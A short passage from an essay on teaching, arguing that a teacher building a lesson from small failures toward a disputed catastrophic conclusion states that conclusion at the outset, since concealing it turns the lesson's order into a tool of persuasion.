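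A gradual order can also hide the conclusion from learners until late in the lesson. Ingrid might have questioned step 1 harder if she had known what it would be used to support. The teacher can say at the start that the lesson covers a disputed argument that ends in catastrophe, and that it begins with small failures because they are easier to follow. This makes the opening less gentle, and some people will leave when they hear it. A teacher who avoids saying it for fear of losing them has begun to choose the order because it persuades.
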